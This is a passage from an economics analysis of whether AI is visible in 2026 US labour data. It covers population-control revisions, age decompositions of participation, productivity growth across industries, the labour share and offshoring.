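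New population controls arrive every January and usually make little difference. From 2023 to 2025 they changed the share of people aged 65 and over by at most 0.14 percentage points, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What’s Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026). In January 2026 they raised it by 0.62 points, more than a normal year of ageing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) gives two reasons. The Census Bureau had been combining the 2020 census's total count with age, sex and race data from other sources, and it switched to the census's own data. It also lowered its estimate of net immigration. The estimated total population hardly changed, but the new estimates included 1.5 million fewer men, mostly aged 25 to 54, and 1.3 million more women, many of them 65 or over.

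The Bureau calculated the December 2025 figures both ways, before seasonal adjustment.

| December 2025 | Old controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 274.8 million | 274.6 million |
| Labour force | 170.7 million | 169.3 million |
| Outside the labour force | 104.1 million | 105.3 million |
| Participation rate | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.1% |

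The official series keeps the old December figures because the Bureau does not usually revise earlier months. An error that had built up since April 2020 therefore disappears in one step between December and January. Series for smaller groups can have larger breaks. The recalculation lowers the participation rate of white Americans by 0.7 points. It also lowers their estimated population by 5.6 million, partly because the new estimates count more people as multiracial.

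This step explains the drop of about a million workers that Rainey reported. The official labour force fell by 1.04 million, from 171.54 million in November 2025 to 170.51 million in November 2026. The new controls alone removed 1.42 million, so without them the labour force would have grown by roughly 380,000.

The gain of 337,000 that Berger found comes from a more careful version of the same correction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* multiplies each earlier month's labour force by two factors. One corrects the size of the population in that month, and the other, about 0.9925 for the labour force, corrects its mix. The Bureau calculated the second factor from the December 2025 figures and applied it to every month back to April 2020, which assumes that the mix was as wrong in 2020 as in 2025. That assumption is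 doubtful for the early years but nearly harmless for November 2025, only a month earlier than those figures.

Multiplying the official participation rate for November 2025, 62.46%, by the same factor of 0.9925 corrects it to 62.0%. A year later the rate was 61.8%, so the true fall was probably about 0.2 points, not the 0.6 in the official series. Berger warns that new population estimates, which the Census Bureau will publish within weeks, could still turn the gain in workers into a loss.

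### Bick's decomposition

Alexander Bick, an economist at the St. Louis Fed, used the shift-share formula with midpoint weights to decompose the decline from December to June. The first four columns of figures below are his, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Age | Rate in June 2026 | Change in rate | Share in June 2026 | Change in share | Within-group change | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
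| 16–24 | 55.2% | −0.27 | 14.4% | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 25–54 | 83.3% | −0.47 | 47.3% | −0.55 | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| 55–64 | 66.2% | −0.68 | 14.7% | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 65 and over | 19.0% | +0.13 | 23.6% | +0.84 | +0.03 | −0.36 |
| All | 61.6% | −0.82 | 100% | 0 | −0.33 | −0.49 |

People aged 25 to 54 made up 47.6% of the population on average over the two months, so their within-group change is 0.476 × (−0.47), or −0.22. A group's composition effect is the change in its share multiplied by the difference between its average rate and the average overall rate of 62.0%. For people aged 65 and over, that is 0.0084 × (18.9 − 62.0), or −0.36. Subtracting the overall rate doesn't change the column's total, but it makes the effect negative when a low-participation group grows.

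Bick then split the composition effect of −0.49 in two. He extended each group's 2025 trend into 2026 and attributed any jump away from it in January to the new controls. They account for −0.35, or 43% of the fall. Ordinary ageing accounts for −0.14, or 16%, and the within-group change of −0.33 makes up the remaining 41%. (The published fall was slightly larger, 0.90 points, because the Bureau adjusts the overall rate for the seasons separately from the rates of the age groups.)

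Bick's figure for the effect of the new controls may be too low. The Bureau's two estimates for December differ by 0.46 points before rounding. Bick grouped people only by age, but the new controls also changed the balance of men and women within age groups, and women participate less than men. A decomposition by age counts that part of the correction as within-group change. If his figure is too low for this reason, the controls account for around 0.1 points of his −0.33.

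Up to May, the within-group change had contributed only 0.09 points of a 0.56-point fall, about the amount the controls could explain. Almost all the rest of the within-group change came in June.

### Windows and age bands

The advocacy group Employ America compared July 2025 with July 2026 and attributed more of the fall in participation to demography. Participation fell by roughly 0.80 percentage points, of which the group attributed 0.55 to changing age shares and 0.11 to lower participation among people aged 65 and over, leaving about 0.14 for everyone younger. Bick also looked at a seven-year period, over which ageing alone would have lowered participation by more than it actually fell.

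| Period | Change in participation | Composition effect | Within-group change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to May 2026 (Bick) | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.09 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 (Bick) | −0.82 | −0.49 | −0.33 |
| July 2025 to July 2026 (Employ America) | −0.80 | −0.55 | −0.25 |
| June 2019 to June 2026 (Bick) | −1.5 | −1.7 | +0.2 |

Adding one month to the first window more than triples the within-group change. In the long window, the gains of earlier years can hide a sharp drop in one recent month. Ageing lowers participation by about 0.02 points a month, which is easy to miss over half a year but adds up to a large decline over seven years. Short windows are better for detecting early signs of AI's effects, but they are also the noisiest.

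The width of the age bands matters as much. Fortune (2026) reported that participation among people aged 55 and over fell from 37.9% in December to 36.9% in July, and gave the booming stock market as one reason for them to retire early. But this band includes both 60-year-olds, most of whom work, and 75-year-olds, most of whom don't. On Bick's figures, the band's rate fell by 0.79 percentage points between December and June. About 0.19 points came from changes in participation within the 55–64 and 65-and-over groups, and the other 0.60 from a rise in the share of the band aged 65 or over.

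If Bick had used one band for everyone over 55, he would have had to count all 0.79 points as within-group change. His total for within-group change would have gone from −0.33 to about −0.56, or from two fifths of the fall to two thirds, even though the population was the same. Because the choice of age bands affects the result, Employ America used data without seasonal adjustment, the only form in which the Bureau publishes its finer bands. Comparing the same month in two years removes most of the seasonal pattern.

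Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, breaks down the Bureau's long-term projections by age, and they show a Simpson's paradox of this kind. The Bureau expects participation to rise between 2024 and 2034 in each older age group, from 65.9% to 68.6% at ages 55 to 64, from 27.1% to 29.6% at 65 to 74, and from 8.6% to 10.2% at 75 and over. But it expects the overall rate for people aged 55 and over to fall from 38.4% to 36.9%. The official rate reached that projected 2034 level in July 2026, though largely because of the new controls.

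### The prime-age drop in June

Participation among people of prime age, 25 to 54, fell by about 0.6 percentage points in June 2026, or nearly 800,000 people in a group of some 130 million. Ageing can't explain this fall. Apart from the first months of the pandemic, Bick found no monthly move of that size since January 1968. He called it the genuinely concerning number in the year's data, but pointed out that after an unusually strong winter, the rate had only returned to its usual level of 2023 to 2025. He wrote that if the rate kept falling, that would be evidence of a real change in behaviour.

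The labour force participation rate did not keep falling. The monthly rates below come from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database (*Labor Force Participation Rate*, 2025 and 2026).

| Prime-age participation | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 83.4% | 83.5% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| 2026 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.7% |

By September the participation rate had recovered two thirds of its drop and was the same as a year earlier. Participation had also been weak in the summer of 2025 and then rose again, which suggests that the Bureau's seasonal adjustment doesn't fully remove a summer dip. Economists had raised this possibility before the autumn figures came out (Fanzeres, 2026, *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job*). Michael Gapen of Morgan Stanley expected participation to recover and warned that unemployment could rise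 as a result.

Prime-age participation was probably close to 83.6% in November. The share of prime-age people with a job was 80.70% in October, up 0.02 points from September, according to Berger (2026) in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (October)*, and it was still 80.70% in November. Participation was 83.7% in September, so about 3.0% of prime-age people were unemployed that month. With employment unchanged, participation could have dropped by another 0.6 points only if that share had shrunk to 2.4%. But the unemployment rate for everyone aged 25 and over fell from 3.3% in September to 3.2% in November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

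That is hard to reconcile with a large, lasting exit of prime-age workers caused by AI. It is compatible with smaller exits in exposed occupations, and with people leaving one job and returning to a worse one. Levin's explanation, that men stay out of the labour force because they expect no jobs, also has to account for a decline that began long before concerns about chatbots. Participation among prime-age men fell from about 95% around 1970 to 88% in 2015. Economists attribute that decline to several causes, including changes in disability payments and in how acceptable it is not to work.

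### Immigration

Foreign-born adults have a higher participation rate than native-born adults, at 66.3% against 61.6%, according to Gioino. The national rate therefore falls when fewer foreign-born adults arrive or more leave, but the effect is small because the gap is under five percentage points. If one million foreign-born adults left a population of 276 million, the national rate would fall by less than 0.02 percentage points. Nearly 20 million would have to leave to produce all of Bick's within-group change.

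Immigration can affect the participation figures in two other ways. Immigrants tend to be younger, so their absence makes the population age faster, which a decomposition by age already counts as composition. Some immigrants may also stay in the country but stop working, perhaps because they fear deportation. Fanzeres notes that this would lower participation more, and it would appear as within-group change.

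Neither is easy to measure, because the population controls don't include country of birth. If immigrants become less willing to answer the survey, the Census Bureau gives more weight to respondents of the same age, sex, race and ethnicity, whether or not they are immigrants. The survey can then overstate the decline in the foreign-born population and miss part of what happened to the immigrants who stayed.

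The effect on the size of the labour force is much larger than on the participation rate, because each worker who doesn't arrive makes the labour force one person smaller. Laura Ullrich of Indeed Hiring Lab argued that this was why hiring looked weak in June. Firms may have wanted to hire but couldn't find people. If she is right, poor job growth is a weaker sign of low demand for workers than it used to be.

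### What ageing leaves over

With the population controls corrected, participation fell by about 0.2 percentage points in the year to November. Bick estimates that a normal year of ageing lowers it by 0.25 points. Ageing can therefore account for the whole fall, with no net withdrawal from work among people of a given age. The estimate is rough, and an error of 0.1 points would be about 276,000 people. But it supports the continuity reading of the national participation rate rather more clearly than the figures available in the summer did.

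PIMCO made the opposite case in the summer. It calculated that unemployment in July would have been 5.6% instead of 4.1% if participation had stayed at its December level. The arithmetic is right, but the calculation counts everyone missing from the labour force as unemployed. Some of them had never been in the labour force, since PIMCO itself attributed almost 40% of the decline to the new controls. Removing Bick's estimates for the controls and for seven months of ageing lowers the hypothetical rate to 4.9%. The same calculation for November gives almost exactly the actual unemployment rate.

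PIMCO also cited a fall in the chance that a person without a job finds one within a month, from between 6% and 7% just after the pandemic to 5%. The measure covers people who aren't looking for work, including retired people, so it falls as more people retire. Retirement doesn't seem to explain the whole fall, because PIMCO found that the fall was concentrated among prime-age and college-educated people. Participation can stay steady while the chance of finding work falls if people keep looking for longer.

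The number of people who had given up looking did not increase either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 5.7 million people outside the labour force said in August that they wanted a job, and 441,000 of them counted as discouraged, meaning they believed no work was available for them. By November the figures were 5.5 million and 328,000. But the survey question can miss some people who have given up, because a 61-year-old who lost her job to software, searched for a year and now calls herself retired may answer that she doesn't want work.

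### Retirement as a possible effect of AI

A decomposition by age holds the population's age mix fixed but lets participation within each age group vary. If AI leads someone aged 55 to 64 to retire, participation in that group falls, and the decomposition counts the departure as within-group change, alongside departures due to a rising stock market or bad health. Splitting the figures by age can therefore preserve an effect of AI on retirement, but it can't show that AI was the cause.

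Any such effect looks modest so far. A straight line between the Bureau's projected figures for 2024 and 2034 puts participation at ages 55 to 64 at about 66.4% in June 2026. Bick's figure is 66.2%. The shortfall is roughly 100,000 people, and this group has had falls several times larger within a single month, for instance in early 2025. The projection matters because participation at these ages was expected to rise, so a comparison with the previous year could show a flat rate and miss some early retirement.

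Some early retirement also predates current AI systems. The Atlanta Fed (2025) found that ageing and retirements beyond the earlier trend had both lowered participation among people over 55 since the start of the pandemic. Payrolls may even show the opposite trend. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that workers in the same jobs are older than in the past, which is consistent with fewer young people entering work and fewer older people leaving it.

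AI could still affect the age mix if it weakened demand for workers and so discouraged immigration. Age shares would then partly mediate AI's effect, and holding them fixed would remove that part. This is a remote concern in 2026, because government policy was the main reason for the decline in immigration. Ullrich reports that demographics outweighed AI in every version of Indeed's model of the labour force up to 2040. But AI can severely damage one industry even when ageing dominates the national total. In the model's more disruptive scenario, unemployment in the information sector is 21.2% by 2032.

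A decomposition by age is most likely to miss AI's effect when firms do not replace workers who retire on schedule. Suppose three of an insurer's ten claims assessors retire at 66, and the insurer replaces none of them because AI now handles routine claims. The retirements count as ordinary ageing, and nobody loses a job. The harm falls on the three people who would have been hired, who may be working elsewhere for lower pay, still looking for work, or back at university. If only those back at university leave the labour force, participation hardly changes. With many older workers retiring each year, firms can cut many jobs this way while unemployment stays low.

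## Productivity and labour's share of income

An insurer that settles the same number of claims with seven assessors instead of ten has raised its labour productivity, or output per hour worked. If many firms are doing the same with AI, national productivity should grow faster. If those firms keep the savings, the labour share (the part of income that workers receive as wages and benefits) should fall. In the United States, productivity growth has picked up since 2022, and the labour share reached its lowest level on record in 2026. But both figures are averages over very different industries and firms, and the labour share was falling long before firms used chatbots.

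### Growth within industries and shifts between them

Suppose an economy consists of software firms, which produce $120 of output per hour of work, and restaurants, which produce $30.

| | Start | Workers move to software | Restaurants close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in software | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Hours in restaurants | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Total output | $4,800 | $5,700 | $3,300 |
| Output per hour | $48 | $57 | $66 |

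When ten hours of work move from restaurants to software, output per hour rises by 19%, although neither industry has become more productive. If most of the restaurants close instead, output per hour rises by 38%, even though total output falls by almost a third.

Economists usually decompose growth rates instead of dollar amounts. Let v be an industry's share of value added (the value of its output minus the materials and services it buys) and h its share of hours. Let g be the growth of its output per hour and n the growth of its hours. For small changes,

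productivity growth = Σ v × g + Σ (v − h) × n

The first sum is growth within industries and the second is the composition effect. In the example, software starts with 50% of value added but only 20% of hours. When workers move from restaurants to software, software hours grow by 50% and restaurant hours fall by 12.5%. The second sum is 0.3 × 50 + (−0.3) × (−12.5) = 18.75%, which is the whole productivity gain.

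AI could also make the composition effect negative. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, points out in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group that sectors with slow productivity growth can absorb workers no longer needed in sectors where productivity grows faster. Suppose AI lets the software firms produce the same $2,400 in ten hours instead of twenty, and the displaced programmers find work in restaurants. Productivity in software would double, but output per hour across the economy would rise by only 6%, to $51.

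The formula also applies to firms within an industry. Growth "within" retail may mean that each shop sells more per hour or that efficient chains have taken customers from inefficient ones, and industry data can't distinguish the two.

### Adjusting for the skill mix

Changes in who works at a firm have a similar effect. Suppose a consultancy's junior staff work 60 hours and produce $40 an hour, while its senior staff work 40 hours and produce $90 an hour. If the firm halves its junior hours and nothing else changes, average output per hour rises by 14%, from $60 to $68.57, though nobody has become more productive and total output has fallen by a fifth.

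Statisticians remove this effect by sorting hours by workers' age, education and sex, then weighting the growth of each group's hours by its share of total pay. They use pay as a proxy for what an hour of each kind of work produces. If the consultancy pays everyone 60% of what they produce, juniors receive 40% of the payroll. Halving their hours lowers skill-weighted hours by 20%, although ordinary hours fall by 30%. Output also falls by 20%, so output per skill-weighted hour is unchanged and the 14% gain was entirely a composition effect.

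If AI does the work of the juniors who left, so that output stays the same, output per hour rises by 43% and output per skill-weighted hour by 25%. Weighting hours by skill removes the effect of a more senior staff but keeps the gain from AI. This method depends on pay matching what people produce, which is doubtful for trainees whom a firm hires partly for their future value.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes this adjustment in its estimates of total factor productivity, which compare output with labour and capital combined, but not in the quarterly figure that newspapers quote. The technical notes to its *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) list the characteristics of the workforce among the many influences on that figure.

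The layoffs of low-paid workers that raised average pay in 2020 also distorted measured productivity. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 10.6% in the second quarter of that year, according to investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020). Many of those workers returned in the third quarter, but productivity still grew at an annual rate of 4.6% because output grew faster (43.4%) than hours (37.1%), according to the revised figures in investingLive's *US nonfarm productivity for 3Q (F) +4.6% vs. +4.9% estimate* (2020). Syverson attributes most of the pandemic rise and fall in productivity to the mix of workers and to how fully firms used their capacity.

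A loss of junior workers could explain only a small part of the faster productivity growth since 2022. If a group that works 2% of all hours and produces half the average output per hour loses a fifth of its hours, total hours fall by 0.4% and output by 0.2%. Output per hour therefore rises by 0.2%, but only once. Growth has exceeded its earlier rate by several times that amount every year.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

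The usual US productivity figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. It leaves out farms, government, non-profit institutions and households. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Preliminary* (2026).

| | 2025 Q2 | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | 2026 Q3 |
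|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, annual rate | 4.2% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% |

The Bureau first estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). In December it raised the estimate to 4.9% after a sharp upward revision to GDP (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). Reuters suggested the surge could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month that quarter while the economy grew quickly.

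A single quarter is a weak basis for that conclusion. The Bureau first estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%, revised it to 0.3% and then revised it back to 0.8%. In the slightly broader business sector, which includes farms, first-quarter growth was the weakest of the year in both 2024 and 2025, so the seasonal adjustment may be imperfect.

Measuring productivity growth over four quarters avoids most of the seasonal problem. Four-quarter growth was 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to an early estimate reported by Hiring Lab, and 2.2% in the second. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put it at 2.1% in the third quarter, and the December revision raises that by about 0.3 points, to about 2.4%. (The rates in the table compound to slightly less because the Bureau has also revised some earlier quarters.) On this measure there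 is no surge, and growth in 2026 looks much like growth in 2025.

Whether recent productivity growth looks fast depends on where the comparison starts, as it did for participation. Productivity grew by 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is well above the 1.5% annual rate from 2007 to 2019 but the same as the average since 1947.

The Bureau may also be counting too few hours. Fleming, in *Q1 2026*, an analysis for a British productivity research group, explains that many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give the Bureau but leave them out of their unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. The Bureau uses those reports to correct its job counts each year, which can remove people who are working. Fleming doesn't estimate the size of the error. If the undercount grew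 each year by 0.3% of all hours, it would account for almost half of the rise in productivity growth that Syverson finds, from 1.5% to 2.2% a year.

### A few industries account for most gains

If AI were making office work of all kinds more efficient, productivity should be rising in many industries. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, tests this by comparing 2010 to 2019 with the period from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. It multiplies each industry's growth in output per hour by the industry's share of value added, which gives the industry's term in the first sum of the growth formula. These terms sum to about 1.2 percentage points a year in the earlier period and 2.5 in the later one.

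They then ranked detailed industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and added up the contributions in that order. In the later period, the contributions of the lowest-ranked industries, which made up about 64% of value added, summed to roughly zero, so the remaining 36% produced the whole net increase. Retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate contributed most. They had also led before the pandemic, but their contributions nearly doubled on average. Wholesale trade's contribution went from positive to negative.

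The gains were uneven within these sectors too. In the information sector, contributions shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications to publishing and to data processing and hosting. In professional services, the gains came mainly from computer systems design and a miscellaneous category.

The method probably exaggerates how much more concentrated growth has become. Ranking industries by measured growth pushes those with upward errors towards the top and those with downward errors towards the bottom, so the curve would dip and then climb even if every industry grew at the same rate. The later period has 12 quarters and the earlier one has 40, so if quarterly errors are random, an industry's average would be about 1.8 times as noisy in the later period.

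Çakır Melek and Miller measured AI adoption with a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI. Productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where adoption was ten points higher, and adoption accounted for 19% of the variation between industries. But it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution had changed since the 2010s. For example, manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers reported using AI.

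A small industry can gain a lot from AI and barely affect the national total, so the weak second relationship doesn't show that AI is useless to those who adopt it. The first relationship doesn't prove that AI works either, because it is based only on growth rates from the later period. The information industry was already among the leading contributors in the 2010s, and firms in fast-growing industries may have adopted AI sooner.

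The adoption figure is also crude because it counts a firm where two people use a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Fleming reports that 19.8% of firms said in April 2026 that they used AI in some business function. The share was 10% the previous October, but the October survey asked about the use of AI in producing goods and services, so much of the increase reflects the new wording. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, half of the technology firms had built AI deeply into their processes in 2025, compared with fewer than 6% of the others, according to MIT research that Fleming cites.

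### Brynjolfsson, Syverson and the data centres

Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote the "canaries" study of young workers together with Chandar and Chen, thinks AI's productivity gains have begun to show. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He argued that firms were moving from investing in AI to earning returns on it. The Bureau later put growth in 2025 at 2.1%, a smaller acceleration than he had estimated.

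His argument rests on the productivity J-curve, a theory he developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain staff and reorganise its work. Suppose 5 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its processes. They are building something of lasting value, but national accounts don't count it as output, so measured productivity falls by about 5%. When the new processes start to pay off, statisticians count the extra output but not the earlier investment that made it possible, so they overstate productivity growth. For earlier technologies, they could have understated growth for well over a decade before that point.

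Syverson accepts the theory but doubts that anyone can yet tell where AI is on the curve. The theory is hard to test with national figures, since slow growth fits the early phase and fast growth fits the later one. Syverson notes that productivity began to accelerate in mid-2022, when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy. ChatGPT wasn't released until that November. The timing fits better with a rise in business formation and job switching after the pandemic. AI could have started contributing since then, and he thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

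Like the Kansas City economists, Syverson compared sectors, but he weighted productivity growth by hours worked and compared 2019–25 with 2007–19. Sectors with more AI adoption had larger increases in their contributions to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail productivity accelerated sharply although the sector adopted little AI, and excluding retail more than doubles the correlation. Syverson rightly describes excluding it as living "dangerously", because dropping one inconvenient sector can improve almost any correlation.

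Another explanation is data centre construction, which involves AI but doesn't require anyone to work better with it. Hosting companies produce a lot of value with few staff, so their expansion raises average output per hour even if every accountant and shop assistant works as before. The Kansas City study found growing contributions from hosting and computer systems design, which fits this account. Demand for equipment may also contribute. Makers of durable goods raised output at an annual rate of 8.9% in the second quarter of 2026 and output per hour at 3.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

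But factories can't explain the third-quarter surge. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the first estimate, when the figure for all nonfarm businesses was 3.6%. And much of the equipment comes from abroad. Net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. An imported server adds to investment and is subtracted again as an import, so buying one doesn't raise GDP. (Imports can distort productivity in other ways when firms move work abroad.)

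Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that most of the gains predate AI. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and tighter hiring after the pandemic. Through 2025, the industry figures fit his view better than Brynjolfsson's. Neither industry study covers 2026, so they can't show what happened that year. If using AI, rather than building it, is now raising productivity, growth should spread to industries such as insurance and law, which use AI heavily but neither build nor host it.

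### Two measures of the labour share

Productivity figures don't show who receives the extra output. The labour share measures how much of total income goes to workers, but it has two official US versions, which commentators often confuse. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), for instance, used the figure for nonfarm businesses.

| | Nonfarm business labour share | Employee compensation in gross domestic income |
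|---|---|---|
| Part of the economy | Nonfarm businesses, about 76% of GDP | The whole economy |
| Self-employed people | Includes an estimate of their pay | Leaves out their pay |
| Latest level in 2026 | 52.8% in Q2, about 52.4% in Q3 | 49.6% in Q3 |
| Records begin | 1947 | 1929 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the business measure. It peaked at 66.2% in 1960, according to Phillips, and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest on record. The Bureau's index of the same measure, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), fell by another estimated 0.7% in the third quarter. These figures also get revised, so Hiring Lab reported 54.1% for the first quarter and Phillips later reported 53.7%.

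US gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country, including rents, profits and depreciation. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of it in the third quarter, so 2026 may be the first year on record in which employees receive less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That threshold has no special significance, and the share is below it partly because the measure excludes the pay of the self-employed.

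Both measures are poor at detecting harm to freelancers. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If AI halves a freelance translator's fees, the Bureau still credits her with an average employee's hourly pay, so the business measure doesn't fall. The measure based on gross domestic income doesn't count her pay.

Tax law creates an error in the opposite direction. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, discusses it in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* A dentist who owns her practice can take her earnings as salary or as profit. Changes in the tax code have encouraged such owners to choose profit, which lowers the labour share even though they do the same work for the same money. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimate that this accounts for about a third of the decline in the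 labour share.

Bernstein also notes that the labour share includes the pay of the highest earners. If executives got large raises while everyone else's pay stayed the same, the share could rise. A stable labour share therefore doesn't mean that typical workers' pay is keeping up with productivity.

### Pay, prices and productivity in 2026

Bernstein gives a simple formula for changes in the share:

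growth of the labour share ≈ growth of hourly pay − inflation − productivity growth

Here, pay includes benefits, and inflation is the rise in the prices of what businesses produce. If a firm's workers produce 3% more per hour and their hourly pay rises by 1% while its prices stay the same, the firm's labour share falls by about 2% (not two percentage points).

Under the formula, the two record lows of 2026 have quite different explanations. In the second quarter, hourly pay grew faster than productivity, at an annual rate of 2.7% compared with 1.4%, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The labour share still fell because prices rose at a rate of 7.0%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose at a rate of 43%, the fastest since 2021. Roytburg describes the inflation of that spring and summer as driven by oil. American oil producers earn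 more when the oil price rises without having to hire or pay more, so part of the fall in the labour share probably had nothing to do with AI.

For the third quarter, the Bureau's first estimates imply that pay grew at about 2.9%, prices at 2.0% and productivity at 3.6%. This time productivity growth lowered labour's share more than inflation did. The displacement reading predicts this pattern, but this is only one quarter, and a burst of productivity growth from any cause would have had the same effect.

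### Falls inside firms and shifts between them

The labour share can be decomposed like an employment rate, with shares of value added in place of shares of the population. Suppose half of an industry's value added comes from firms that pay 70% of it to workers and half from firms that pay 30%. The industry's labour share is 50%. It falls to 46% if every firm's labour share drops by four points, or if the firms with low labour shares grow to 60% of the industry's value added and no firm's labour share changes.

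The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) decomposes the fall in labour's share of income across fourteen major sectors. Its measure, the payroll share, covers wages and salaries but not benefits. In 1999–2004, 2007–12 and 2019–24, the fall came from within sectors, and shifts between sectors contributed almost nothing. The post-pandemic decline also followed the course of earlier recoveries. Richard Audoly, who worked on the analysis, told S&P Global (2026) that the labour share seemed to be falling "across all industries".

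In 2020 David Autor and four co-authors argued that "superstar" firms explain much of the long decline in labour's share of income. New technology and global markets let the most efficient firms win a larger part of their industry's sales. These firms charge prices well above their costs and spend a small part of their revenue on workers, so the industry's labour share falls as they grow. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) summarises this argument and a finding by Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent that, between 1967 and 2012, the labour share of the typical American manufacturer rose by three percentage points while that of manufacturing as a whole fell by twenty.

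The two sets of results are compatible. When a superstar retailer takes customers from small shops, value added moves between firms but stays in retail, so the New York Fed's method counts the resulting fall in labour's share as within-sector. The measured composition effect therefore depends on how broad the groups are, as it did with age bands for participation.

Kehrig and Vincent's explanation differs from Autor's. They found that the plants responsible for the decline had not started with low labour shares. Their labour shares fell as they grew, and usually recovered after five to eight years. Suppose every plant in an industry has a labour share of 60%, and one doubles from 10% to 20% of value added while its labour share drops to 30%. The industry's share falls by six points, to 54%. The change inside the plant explains three of those points if plants are weighted by their share of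 value added in the starting year, and all six if the end year is used. How much of such a fall counts as "within" or "between" firms therefore depends partly on the choice of weights.

Economists also disagree about what let these firms grow. According to *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share*, Harrison studied millions of firm records and attributed the decline in labour's share mainly to technological change and less to market power. Kehrig and Vincent found that plants with low labour shares could charge higher prices than similar plants, which suggests that demand for their products mattered too.

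### Patterns that would point to AI

If AI is replacing workers' tasks, the labour share should fall in firms after they adopt it, and by more where AI can do more of the work. Hours or pay in those firms should lag behind output even when their prices are stable. A fall across all industries, including those that use little AI, suggests common causes such as inflation or weaker bargaining power. The evidence through 2024 favours older causes like these, partly because the share dropped sharply in the 2000s and, according to Phillips, JPMorgan's Michael Feroli found that the return on capital shifted upward around the pandemic.

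Even if the fall in labour's share were concentrated in industries exposed to AI, an analyst would need to check it against tax records. Zidar and Zwick found that most of the pay reclassified as profit was in professional services, finance and health care. Professional services and finance are also among the sectors that use AI most, so an analyst could mistake the effect of a tax strategy for the effect of automation.

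Growth of firms with low labour shares is harder to interpret because it is an old trend that AI could strengthen. Daco expects large firms to capture the first gains from AI, as they did with railways and the internet. If AI helps them win customers from smaller competitors, the mix of firms is a mediator of AI's effect on the labour share, so analysts shouldn't hold it fixed. Chip makers and hosting companies could also lower the national labour share by growing, even if they replace no workers. Workers elsewhere would then keep their jobs and pay but receive a smaller share of a larger national income.

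Rising wages wouldn't rule out that AI is lowering labour's share of income. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute AI for labour, measured by an elasticity, σ. More AI lowers the labour share if σ is above 1, but raises real wages as long as σ is below 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is one third, more AI raises real wages and lowers the labour share for any σ between 1 and 3.

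To tell these cases apart, researchers need records that follow individual firms before and after they adopt AI. The Economic Census, the main source for work on superstar firms, takes place only every five years. The New York Fed's decomposition stops in 2024, before both record lows of 2026.

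## Work moved abroad

A firm that maintains its output with fewer employees at home may have adopted AI, or it may have moved work to another country, which is called offshoring. American job statistics cover only jobs in the United States, so they can make AI's effect look larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose a bank employs 100 support agents in Ohio and pays a contractor in Manila for the work of 200 more. If the bank cuts 40 jobs in Ohio and the contractor adds 40 in Manila, US data show a sharp fall in an occupation with high AI exposure. An analyst could easily blame AI, although 300 people still do the work. If instead a chatbot takes over the simplest calls and the contractor cuts 40 jobs, AI has replaced 40 people but US employment hasn't changed.

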